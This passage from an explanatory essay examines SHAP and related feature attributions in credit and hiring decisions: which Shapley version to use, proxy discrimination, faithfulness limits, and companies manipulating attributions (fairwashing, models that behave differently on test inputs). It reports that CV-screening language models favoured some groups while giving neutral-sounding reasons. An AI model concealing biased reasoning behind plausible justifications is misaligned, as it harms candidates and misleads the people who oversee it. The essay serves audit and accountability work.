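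But a feature the model uses can also get an attribution of zero if its value is average, so the applicant still needs a list of the model's inputs. Interventional attributions can then show how much each input contributed relative to the background data.

Using a single baseline also gives unused features zero, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove that it is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms about the model itself. The method assumes that the person chosen as the baseline is a sensible comparison. They suggest giving that person the same unchangeable characteristics as the applicant, so that a refused borrower sees only features that she can change. This might help her plan, but it would also hide age discrimination, because if the baseline person is as old as she is, her age receives zero however heavily the model penalises it.

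### Did the result depend on a proxy for my ethnicity?

When features are correlated, the interventional Shapley value can be correct but unhelpful. Suppose a model deducts 40 points from everyone who lives in a certain district and doesn't use ethnicity. Half of all applicants belong to an ethnic minority. Of these, 80% live in the district, compared with 20% of the other applicants. The average deduction is 20 points, so an applicant from the district scores 20 points below average. The interventional version gives −20 to the district and 0 to ethnicity, whatever that applicant's ethnicity.

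The conditional version can include ethnicity in the calculation even though the model doesn't use it. A minority applicant from the district then gets −14 for the district and −6 for ethnicity. The −6 shows that the district carries information about ethnicity. Chen, Janizek and colleagues showed the same effect in health data from 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index, and the conditional version still gave it a share of the prediction because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. They see this as a way to detect hidden dependence on a sensitive feature.

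Her neighbour from the majority has the same score, but he gets −26 for the district and +6 for his ethnicity. The model deducts 40 points from both of them, so her −6 and his +6 do not mean that the lender treated them differently. The same pattern would appear if the model used a more defensible feature, such as income, that differed between the groups. Conditional values show that a feature is associated with ethnicity, but they do not show that using it is unlawful.

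To separate acceptable from unacceptable influences, Frye and colleagues place the features that may legitimately influence the decision first and the sensitive feature after them, so that the sensitive feature is credited only with what the legitimate ones do not explain. They tested this on two artificial datasets of university admissions. In the fair case, men did better only because more women had applied to the more competitive department. In the unfair case, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record. With the department placed first, gender received a value of about zero in the fair case and a clearly different one in the unfair case, whereas ordinary Shapley values did not distinguish the two cases.

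The method works only if someone has decided which features are legitimate. In the district example, ethnicity gets a value of 0 if the district is placed first and −12 if ethnicity is placed first. The mathematics can't determine whether a lender may use the district, and the lender should not settle that legal question through a software setting. The causal version instead requires an assumption about how ethnicity is connected with where people live.

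The lender may also lack the necessary data on ethnic origin, because the GDPR restricts its processing. Even if the lender has the data, one person's attributions are an indirect way to look for discrimination. Chen, Janizek and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies. An authority could compare refusal rates between groups, then check which features explain the difference. An applicant rarely has other people's data, so she would need the authority's help with either method.

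### No version has become the legal standard

The GDPR, the AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive don't prescribe a version of the Shapley value. The European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines recommend disclosing aggregate weights but don't specify how to measure a factor's weight when factors are correlated.

Researchers haven't agreed on a standard either. In 2026, *Verified SHAP* called the interventional version "standard", while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* said the conditional one "has become standard". *InstaSHAP* (2025) also uses the conditional version, arguing that the others overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the patterns in the data. The most widely used open-source packages compute interventional values, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. A lender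 that doesn't consider which version to use will therefore probably send interventional values.

Recent work has mostly moved towards separating the questions instead of choosing one Shapley value as right. *Null importance* (2026) defines different senses of "relevant" separately. For instance, a feature is causally irrelevant if forcing it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged, even if the feature helps predict that outcome. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) audits fairness using both interventional and conditional Shapley values on four prediction tasks from US census data.

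Sarpong and Commey support Sundararajan and Najmi's recommendation that anyone who presents Shapley values should say which version they computed. A lender could do this in one sentence of its letter, and an authority that recalculates the attributions would then know whether to expect 0 or −0.9 for a feature like the unused district.

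## Do attributions describe what the model does?

Suppose an honest lender runs the attribution software on the model it actually used and sends the refused applicant the result, "missed payments −30, income −5". Calling this list correct could mean that the numbers add up to the gap between her score and the baseline, that they identify the features that mattered, or that they predict how her score would change if her data did. SHAP guarantees the first of these but not the other two.

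The sum is a weak test, because a list with −5 for missed payments and −30 for income would add up just as well. Sarpong and Commey note that some researchers still use it to measure faithfulness, although methods like SHAP pass it by construction. Stricter tests alter the inputs. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction falls when the features with the largest attributions are removed, and sufficiency measures how well those features alone preserve the prediction. Infidelity measures how poorly the attributions predict the change in output when the inputs are altered. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that such criteria disagree, so a method can be faithful by one but not by another.

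### Credit for a feature that played no part

A hypothetical lender accepts existing customers who have a clean payment record and new customers who have a guarantor. An existing customer with a missed payment applies and names a guarantor. The lender rejects her. Her guarantor makes no difference because the lender considers guarantors only for new customers.

Her guarantor nevertheless receives a positive Shapley value. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, study the same function with unnamed inputs, (x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃). An acceptance counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the unknown features take every combination of values equally often. The guarantor then changes the average output as follows:

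- With nothing else known, from 1/2 to 3/4.
- Once the model knows that she is an existing customer, not at all.
- Once it knows only that her record is poor, from 1/4 to 1/2.
- Once it knows both, not at all.

Shapley's formula weights these four cases by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives the guarantor 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. Being an existing customer gets −1/4 and the payment record −3/8. The three values add up to −1/2, the difference between her refusal and the average output.

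A feature used in the decision can also receive a Shapley value of 0. If her record were clean, the lender would accept her under its rule for existing customers, but being an existing customer would have a Shapley value of 0.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows both errors at once in a model with two features. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. Otherwise it is 3/2 if the second feature is 1 and −1/2 if the second feature is 0. For a person with 1 on both, the first feature alone settles the output, but its Shapley value is 0, because it adds 1/4 when it is counted first and subtracts 1/4 when it is counted second. The second feature gets all of the 1/4 difference between the output and the average. Létoffé and colleagues also construct models with smooth, continuous outputs that have the same problem, so it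 isn't limited to yes-or-no rules.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a feature that can't affect the prediction in any explanation may receive the largest Shapley value, and that this gap is too large to defend by saying Shapley values measure something other than relevance to a particular result. It also points out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised a contribution of zero for a feature with no influence on the prediction. That promise holds only for a feature the model never uses for anyone, so a feature that made no difference in one person's case can still receive a nonzero value.

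The defence is right about the mathematics. The guarantor's 1/8 describes how the average output changes as information about the customer is added, and a different value function could give a different number. But a customer who reads "guarantor +1/8" will think the lender counted the guarantor in her favour when it did not.

### Explanations that guarantee the result

Huang and Marques-Silva prefer explanations based on logic. They look for a set of features whose values guarantee the result whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. For the refused customer, the only such set is "existing customer" and "missed payment". She can read this as a rule that the lender refuses existing customers who have missed a payment. A feature is relevant only if it belongs to at least one such set, so her guarantor is irrelevant.

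A result can have several of these sets. The accepted customer has two. Her clean record and her status as an existing customer together guarantee acceptance, and so do her clean record and her guarantor.

Software can find one of these sets quickly for a decision tree, but the task is computationally hard for many other models, and the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. The guarantee also covers every combination of values, including ones that hardly exist among real people. For a model with dozens of features, the set may therefore have to be long, because an unusual combination of values for the remaining features could otherwise reverse the result. The explanation also doesn't rank the features in the set.

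In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that anyone could repair the Shapley value without making it too slow to compute for some common classes of model. Létoffé and colleagues have since proposed a corrected score. It keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function, so that v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the result and 0 if they don't. They approximate this score by sampling. The table applies both versions to the two customers.

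| Feature | Refused: Shapley value | Refused: corrected score | Accepted: Shapley value | Accepted: corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customer | −1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Payment record | −3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | +1/8 | 0 | +1/8 | 1/6 |

The corrected scores are zero for exactly the irrelevant features. But they are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature helped or hurt. They also explain the decision rather than the number of points. For complex models, the software checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so a set that passes may still fail on a case outside the sample.

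Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from their software and the standard SHAP software on eleven data sets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top features. The average overlap ranged from 0 for a model that recognises handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small decision tree. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially unrelated, which is too strong for the decision tree. The comparison also can't show that SHAP is wrong, because it uses the corrected scores as the standard.

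Huang and Marques-Silva also tested whether the SHAP software ranks features in the same order as exact Shapley values do. This test is harder to dismiss because it judges SHAP by its own definition. Across 3,200 predictions by small decision trees, the software ranked all the features correctly for only 113, or 3.5%.

### What would happen if the data changed?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that a negative attribution for income can be worthless as evidence that more income would help, although readers often interpret it that way.

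For example, suppose the applicant earns €30,000 and scores 565, and the lender compares her with one person who earns €50,000, scores 570 and is otherwise identical. Income must then receive an attribution of −5, because the attributions have to add up to the difference between the two scores. Two models can both produce this attribution but respond differently to a raise of €4,000. In one, the score rises steadily between the two incomes, so the raise gives her one more point. In the other, the same raise lowers her score by four points, and the score recovers only at higher incomes.

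The theorem generalises this example under three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, meaning that its numbers add up, and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets what it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both requirements.
- The feature can vary continuously around the person's value, and the background data include cases outside the range of changes in question.
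- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the person with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are.

Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the score rises with income here" and "the score falls with income here". Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of recognising a falling score, over all models in the class that fall there, and specificity the same for a rising one. The theorem states that

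sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. The proof shows that the class contains a model for every combination of behaviour near the person and attribution number, so a reader can't rule out either behaviour from the number alone.

Boosted trees, which many lenders use, produce steps instead of sloping lines, so they don't meet the third condition as written. But a developer could build both income models from steps, and the attribution would still be −5.

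Real training might not produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, one of them about credit approval. They then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tables of data, LIME and methods based on the model's slope sometimes did much better, probably because they use the model's behavior on inputs similar to the person's. But they also failed in many cases, and there was no way to tell in advance when they would work.

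The alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than a known rate. In their example, the user wants to detect whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. If ten features change together, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect this over 90% of the time with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single feature takes only five runs. A lender that wants to tell an applicant whether slightly more income would have helped can therefore check with a few runs, and has no reason to infer the answer from a SHAP value.

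### How far the theorem reaches

"Income −5" remains a true statement about how the model distinguishes the applicant from her comparison group, so the theorem doesn't make SHAP values meaningless. The theorem concerns the effect of small changes near her own data, for a user who knows only that the model belongs to a very broad class. A lender usually knows more. If it has built its model so that a higher income can never lower the score, the falling model in the example is impossible, and the applicant can rely on a higher income not lowering her score without any attribution.

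*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes it as unsurprising that a single number per feature can't capture a complicated model. It also proves that attributions fail for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and it recommends scores for groups of features instead.

Attributions can be exact for additive models, which sum a separate curve or points table for each feature. A feature's interventional Shapley value is then the person's points for that feature minus the average points for it. If the lender also provides the points table for income, the applicant can see how many points they would have received for a different income. Even then, the attributions explain the score, not the refusal.

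### Methods that contradict each other

A lender also has to choose among attribution methods, which often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan refusal where one explanation counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against.

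Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Four of them compare the top features in two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the share of top features that both explanations name.
- Rank agreement also requires each feature to have the same position.
- Sign agreement requires the same direction instead.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.

The other two compare the order of any chosen features, either by rank correlation or by the share of pairs in the same order.

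"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares six attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on several kinds of model. One was a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants from COMPAS, an American tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, possibly because those data have twenty features and the COMPAS data have seven. In a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on photographs, where their rankings of image regions had a correlation of 0.90.

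Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. A slope measures the effect of small changes, while a Shapley value measures a comparison with other people, and both can be right. But a refused applicant usually sees only one list, with no indication that another method would have produced different reasons. Even agreement between two methods wouldn't show that they are correct, since both can make the same mistake.

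Researchers can avoid this problem by generating synthetic data for which they know the right answer. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, created three tasks with twenty features each, of which only five or six affected the outcome. The table shows how well SHAP's and LIME's rankings matched the true ones, and how much of SHAP's total attribution went to irrelevant features.

| Task | SHAP, rank correlation with the truth | LIME, rank correlation with the truth | SHAP, share given to useless features |
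|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 0.64 | 0.70 | 16% |
| Curved relationships | 0.51 | 0.36 | 41% |
| Interactions | 0.47 | 0.23 | 50% |

These figures probably overstate SHAP's errors, because Katakam judged attributions against the rule that generated the data, not against what the neural network learned. The network fitted its training data perfectly but got about 15% of new cases wrong on the two harder tasks, so it may really have used some of the useless features. For those tasks, he also used slopes to define the correct attributions, which favours slope-based methods such as the one he was proposing. On real data about credit card defaults, all five methods he tested performed almost equally well at identifying the features that mattered overall.

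Attributions can also disagree after retraining, because two equally accurate models may rely on correlated features to different degrees, one more on income and the other more on the applicant's district. If the lender switches between them, a feature ranking that stays the same must misdescribe at least one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so a lender should choose faithfulness and accept that the main reason it gives may change with the next version of its model.

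### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks important decisions shouldn't depend on models that need post-hoc explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell which group their case is in.

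This argument is strongest against explanations that use a simpler model to imitate the original. A SHAP value can be a correct summary because it isn't meant to reproduce the model. But the summary can leave out exactly what the applicant wants to know, as the two income models show.

Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data is carefully prepared and the features are meaningful, as they are in most tables of personal data. She also argues on theoretical grounds that if very many different models predict an outcome about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. One of her examples is a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

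According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), boosted trees and combinations of them dominate credit benchmarks, and they outperform readable models such as logistic regression by enough that lending institutions are unwilling to give up the advantage.

The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because logistic regression is a weak baseline. It fits one straight line per feature unless a developer adds more terms, whereas an additive model can fit a different curve to each feature and still be readable. A lender that claims to need a black box should therefore compare it with a well-built additive model on its own data. If the black box is only slightly more accurate, the lender has to weigh that gain against the ability to give every refused applicant an exact explanation. SCHUFA's points table shows that a large credit bureau can use a readable score, though Rudin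 concedes that readable models can take more effort and expertise to build.

### Language models that read applications and CVs

This alternative is hardest to apply to large language models, which some companies use to assess applications. A model that reads a CV has no fixed list of features. Attribution software can treat each word, sentence or section as a feature, and the choice affects the explanation.

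Attributions for language models may not add up to the result they are meant to explain. Companies often set these models to choose words partly at random, so the same text can produce different answers. Shapley's formula uses the value of each group of features several times, and the sum comes out right only if that value stays the same. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) prove in *llmSHAP* that SHAP loses the guarantee that attributions add up if the software queries the model again each time, and that storing and reusing each answer restores it. The stored answer may still be unusual, so the attributions can add up to a result that the model would rarely repeat.

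Removing words can also leave a text unlike anything the model saw in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the text and the model has been trained to handle those changes, for example on texts with gaps. Ordinary language models don't meet the second requirement.

Attributions for text still contain some information about which words affect a prediction. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested several methods on 100 texts with a small decision model. Deleting the words that LIME or KernelSHAP ranked highest changed the prediction more than deleting the words chosen by a simpler method that removes one word at a time. The test suits LIME and KernelSHAP because they also work by deleting groups of words.

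Results are weaker for the direction of an effect than for its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined 116 patterns of activity inside a language model, called features, which researchers can strengthen to observe their effects. SHAP's ranking of the features by importance had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, but no reliable correlation with their direction.

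*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti et al., 2025) gave three language models data on Lending Club borrowers and asked for the probability that each would repay. Explaining one borrower's prediction with SHAP took about 440 calls to the model. All three models generated explanations saying that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely, but SHAP gave high ratios positive values for Gemma 2, which would mean they raised its predicted probability of repayment. Either Gemma 2's explanation or the attribution was wrong, and the experiment can't show which because it used SHAP as the standard. The language models predicted repayment less well than boosted trees, but they were small open models from 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

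The reasons a language model writes for its decisions can also hide discrimination. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had several models screen CVs and told them not to discriminate. After they added realistic details, such as the company's name and culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between groups. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for these decisions. They could also infer race from a candidate's college when the CV contained no name.

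Karvonen and Marks found the bias by changing such details in otherwise identical CVs and running the models again. An employer can do the same for a rejected candidate by replacing the college on the CV and checking whether the model's answer changes. The employer should repeat the comparison many times because the answers can vary at random.

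## Can a company manipulate the attributions it gives?

A lender that tells a refused applicant "Age −20" gives her evidence for a discrimination claim. But the lender also chose the model, attribution method, comparison group and software settings behind that number, and other choices might have made it smaller. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such a situation adversarial because the two sides have opposing interests. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists motives for exploiting this freedom, such as limiting liability, avoiding blame and fairwashing (making an unfair model look fair).

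A company willing to lie could write a smaller number in its letter, because the applicant can't check it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, for automated decisions in general, a company that doesn't have to disclose anything can falsify its results without any clever technique. The company needs a way to manipulate the attribution itself when an auditor, such as a data protection authority, can run the attribution software and compare the output with the letter. Manipulating the attribution also gives the company a better excuse, because an analyst can defend an unusual comparison group or a broad age band but not an invented number.

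The evidence for such techniques comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers used public data sets and acted as the dishonest company themselves. These experiments show that manipulation is possible, but not how often companies do it. The Austrian credit bureau gave its "equal weighting" claim to a real customer, but the court faulted the bureau for telling her too little, not for manipulating an attribution.

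### A model that behaves well when tested

SHAP and LIME run the model on artificial cases, many of which resemble no real person. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits this weakness with a model that distinguishes artificial cases from real ones. The model discriminates against real people but uses a harmless feature to decide artificial cases. Because SHAP and LIME compute their attributions mostly from artificial cases, they report the harmless feature as the main reason.

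Slack and colleagues tested this using data on 6,172 criminal defendants from COMPAS, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They started with models that discriminated completely, such as the German one, which decided by sex alone. The table shows how often the harmless feature replaced the sensitive one as the most important, and how often the model built to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the original.

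| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Decisions unchanged (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Fooling SHAP meant changing between 9% and 25% of the decisions on real cases, whereas the models built to fool LIME changed none. SHAP was also harder to fool when the model judged artificial cases by two harmless features instead of one. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP values must add up, which tends to spread them over several features when no single feature stands out.

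The manipulation failed when the model could not distinguish artificial cases from real ones. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor may catch a company by using a method the company did not prepare for.

Gradient-based methods have a different weakness. Sarpong and Commey describe tiny changes to a neural network's input that barely change the prediction but greatly change the attributions. To exploit this, a lender would have to alter the applicant's data, which she can ask to see under Article 15 of the GDPR.

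### A convenient comparison group

A company can also manipulate attributions without changing the model, by choosing the background data. In the earlier example of default risk, a lender could lower the attribution for the applicant's missed payment by including more people who had also missed one.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) simulates an audit in which a company manipulates its attributions. The auditor finds that a model gives one group worse results, and the company replies that legitimate features explain the gap. To test this, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features. For privacy reasons, the company supplies data on only 200 people from each group. It picks the comparison sample so that the sensitive feature looks unimportant, while keeping its scores close to those in the full data.

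Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks on data about offenders, American incomes, a Portuguese bank's customers and American communities. The median attack reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by about 90% in the offender and bank data and by about half in the other two datasets. The auditor used two statistical tests to compare the scores in the sample with those in the full data. The tests worked as designed, with false alarms in no more than 5% of honest samples, but they consistently failed to detect the fraud because they compared only scores, which the company had matched.

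The auditor could also reproduce the misleading attributions with the standard SHAP software, so reproducing a company's attributions does not prove that the company was honest. Laberge and colleagues designed the attack for interventional Shapley values and did not test it on conditional ones.

This attack needs a model whose features interact. In a plain weighted sum, a feature such as sex contributes the same amount to every comparison between a woman and a man, so the lender can't change it by choosing different men. Weighted sums are less safe when the lender compares an applicant with a mixed group, because it can fill the group with people of her age to hide the effect of age. An auditor who checks the ages in the sample will notice this.

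### Broader age bands

The attribution for a feature also depends on how the company encodes that feature. An exact age of 30 may be unusual among a lender's customers, whereas "under 50" describes most of them. If the software replaces "under 50" with another customer's age band, the new value is often the same, so age seems to matter less.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues measured this effect in census data from Virginia in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025). The two tasks were to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 and whether a person had public health insurance. To test deliberate manipulation, they trained the model on exact ages and then changed only the ages that the attribution software used. For one person in the income data, grouping ages into 12 bands of equal width reduced the attribution for age from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from first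 to fifth place.

Hwang and colleagues then used a program to search for the age bands that made age look least important. These bands usually reduced its apparent importance more than bands of equal width did. The resulting attributions still added up to the model's original decision for 89% to 97% of people, depending on the task and the number of bands. Merging the White and Black categories was enough to bring the importance of race in the insurance data close to zero, and the attributions matched the original decision for 98% of people.

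An auditor can look for mismatches between the attributions and the decisions. When age was grouped into only two bands, the attributions pointed to the wrong decision for about 11% of people in the income data. Hwang and colleagues offer no technical defence, but they want audits to cover how companies prepare their data as well as the model.

Ordinary age bands do less harm than bands chosen to mislead. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a model's predictions for 120 people with ages grouped into three, five or ten standard bands. The SHAP value for age changed by more than its random variation in all six set-ups. But the ranking of the features hardly changed, and the top three were typically the same, so a letter listing only the main reasons would usually have stayed the same.

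Patel also proves that, for KernelSHAP, grouping ages amounts to explaining the unchanged model for a person of a different age. In one set-up, the software treated everyone between 44 and 90 as 67. If a lender scored a 45-year-old on her exact age and sent her attributions computed this way, it would be explaining the score of a 67-year-old. It would be hard to defend this as an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to her.

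### A fairer-looking substitute

Some explanations replace a complicated model with a simpler one that imitates it. Several simple models may imitate it about equally well, so a company can choose the one that looks fairest. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules that mostly match an unfair model's predictions but treat two groups more equally.

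The researchers first considered a group of people who sue together and receive one explanation for all their cases. In American income data, the original model's rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The best substitute agreed with 91% of the original's decisions and had a gap of 6 points. In data on offenders, the gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, but the substitute agreed with only 75% of the decisions. A group that compared the substitute's decisions with the ones its members actually received could notice that a quarter of them didn't match.

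A single complainant is easier to mislead because the substitute has to match only one decision and look fair for similar people. In the income data, the program examined 2,634 rejected women in cases where similar men and women received unequal treatment. For each woman, it found a substitute that gave the same result and showed no gap between men and women.

Later experiments made detection look harder. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such substitutes can also justify decisions about people whose cases the company had not used in building them, and can carry over to other unfair models. An auditor therefore can't rely on new complaints to expose the substitute.

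A company may not need a substitute model if it can choose a convenient real one. Chou and colleagues trained thousands of plausible models on each of four data sets and kept those with an error within 1% of a well-chosen reference model. Among 1,899 applicants for home-equity credit, 12.8% had the decision reversed by at least one of these models, as did 48.5% of 200 German loan applicants. Requiring the models to pass further tests of accuracy and fairness lowered the shares to 9.3% and 35%.

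These results concern decisions, but attributions also differ between similar models. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on medical data about diabetes. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but gave clearly different SHAP values for a person for whom they made the same prediction. So if a rejected applicant complained, a lender could look for a new model that also rejects her but has less embarrassing attributions. Those attributions would be faithful to the new model but would not explain the original decision.

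A company can also manipulate attributions after the model has produced its scores. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) swapped scores between people before the audit, which brought the SHAP value for sex close to zero in a small set of diabetes records.

### Why conflicting interests matter

Bordt and colleagues treat deliberate attacks as only the extreme case of manipulation. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so several methods and settings are defensible and give different answers. The company chooses among them, so even without an attack it can pick an explanation that is hard to contest. An applicant who disputes the attribution cannot show that the company's choice was wrong, and may have no correct number to compare the attribution with.

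They add that people often trust an explanation because they expect to deal with the explainer again. A doctor who keeps misleading patients loses their trust, but a lender that sends one letter to a refused applicant has less to lose. The applicant also can't judge the attributions by whether they look reasonable. In an experiment on breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues found it hard to distinguish the SHAP values of a model with 96% accuracy from those of the same type of model trained on random labels.

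The same software can be useful when the people producing and using the explanations share a goal. The developer of the forum-post classifier, for example, could use LIME's results to find and repair a flaw in the data. A developer can try several methods and investigate where they disagree, and a misleading result wastes only some time. Bordt and colleagues accept such uses, as well as uses in scientific research and, to a degree, medical diagnosis.

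The developer's advantage, however, comes as much from choosing the settings and being able to test the result as from shared interests. If an applicant's lawyer or an authority had the same control, attributions could help them too, even though their interests conflict with the lender's. The argument is therefore strong against attributions that the company computes and selects on its own, but weaker against attributions in general.

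The concern about manipulation applies more to explanations that favour the company than to those that harm it. If a lender reports an attribution of "Age −20", the figure is credible because the lender had good reason to avoid disclosing it, but a list that omits age is poor evidence that age played no part.

Bordt and colleagues go further and call explanations redundant once an examiner can query the model, because she can then test it directly for discrimination with her own data and ignore the company's account. *XAudit* (2022) gives a reason to keep explanations, which substantially reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed in its experiments. But it leaves incorrect explanations to future research, so this benefit is unproven when a company gives misleading ones.

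Readable models would remove much of the choice between explanations. Bordt and colleagues expect them to be harder to manipulate but know of no research that tests them in adversarial settings. A company could still train many readable models and keep the one that suits it.

### Restricting the company's choices

Slack and colleagues' attack depends on unrealistic inputs, so conditional Shapley values, which avoid them, should weaken it. If the software tests the model only on realistic applicants, the lender cannot hide discrimination against them by making the model behave differently on unrealistic inputs. The lender still has to estimate which combinations of feature values are realistic, and if the estimate is poor, the software may again use unrealistic inputs.

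Conditional values also give lenders a new way to play down discrimination, because they can assign part of the attribution to features the model doesn't use, as they did with the district in the earlier example. Suppose a model uses only age, and the lender's file also contains the length of the applicant's credit history, which is as closely correlated with age as the district was with income. The lender could nearly halve the attribution for age by choosing conditional values, and reduce it further by listing the length of the credit history twice, while still reporting correct Shapley values.

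Regulators could remove some of this freedom by prescribing the method, its version, the encoding and the comparison group. Bordt and colleagues see no objective reason to prefer one method over another, but even an arbitrary choice by the regulator would stop companies from picking whichever method suits them. A weaker rule would let companies choose their settings but require them to record their choices before making decisions. A lender could then no longer try ten explanations after a complaint and send the most convenient one, though it could still choose favourable settings at the start.

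An auditor would do better to draw the sample of background data than to test one that the company has drawn. The company in Laberge and colleagues' scenario could cheat because it kept the full data to itself. A data protection authority can demand that data. If privacy prevents this, the company could fix a numbered list of customers in advance and let the auditor pick numbers at random.

Researchers have also tried to detect manipulated explanations by measuring their quality. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated Slack and colleagues' attack and tested a measure called AXE, which doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. AXE always gave the correct explanations a better average score than the manipulated ones. But an average over many explanations doesn't show whether one applicant's letter is honest. *On the Definition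 and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which studies a similar problem in counterfactuals, notes that no strategy can eliminate fairwashing completely.

### What auditors can detect

An auditor's chance of catching manipulation depends on how much the company must disclose. Chou and colleagues compare two kinds of manipulation. In one, the company edits the parameters of a finished model to change a particular result. In the other, it trains many plausible models and keeps the most convenient. The table shows which of these they expect an auditor to catch at each level of access, with access increasing down the rows.

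| The auditor receives | Edited model | Convenient choice among models |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Not caught | Not caught |
| Also the ability to query the model | Not caught | Not caught |
| Also the training data and code | Caught | Not caught |
| Also a plan registered before training | Caught | Caught |

Chou and colleagues also reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, including rules on credit scoring and hiring. All the regulatory areas required some documentation, and most allowed an authority or court to request data or code. None required companies to register a plan in advance. Registration is impractical for models that companies keep updating, so Chou and colleagues recommend dated versions for these. An authority could then judge a contested decision by the version of the model that produced it.

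Even an auditor who can query the model may receive false answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, within its model of an audit, that fairwashing is undetectable if all the auditor's information comes from the company. The auditor therefore needs a second trusted source, even an imperfect one. Letters sent to real applicants could serve as this source, because they show what the company decided before the audit began.

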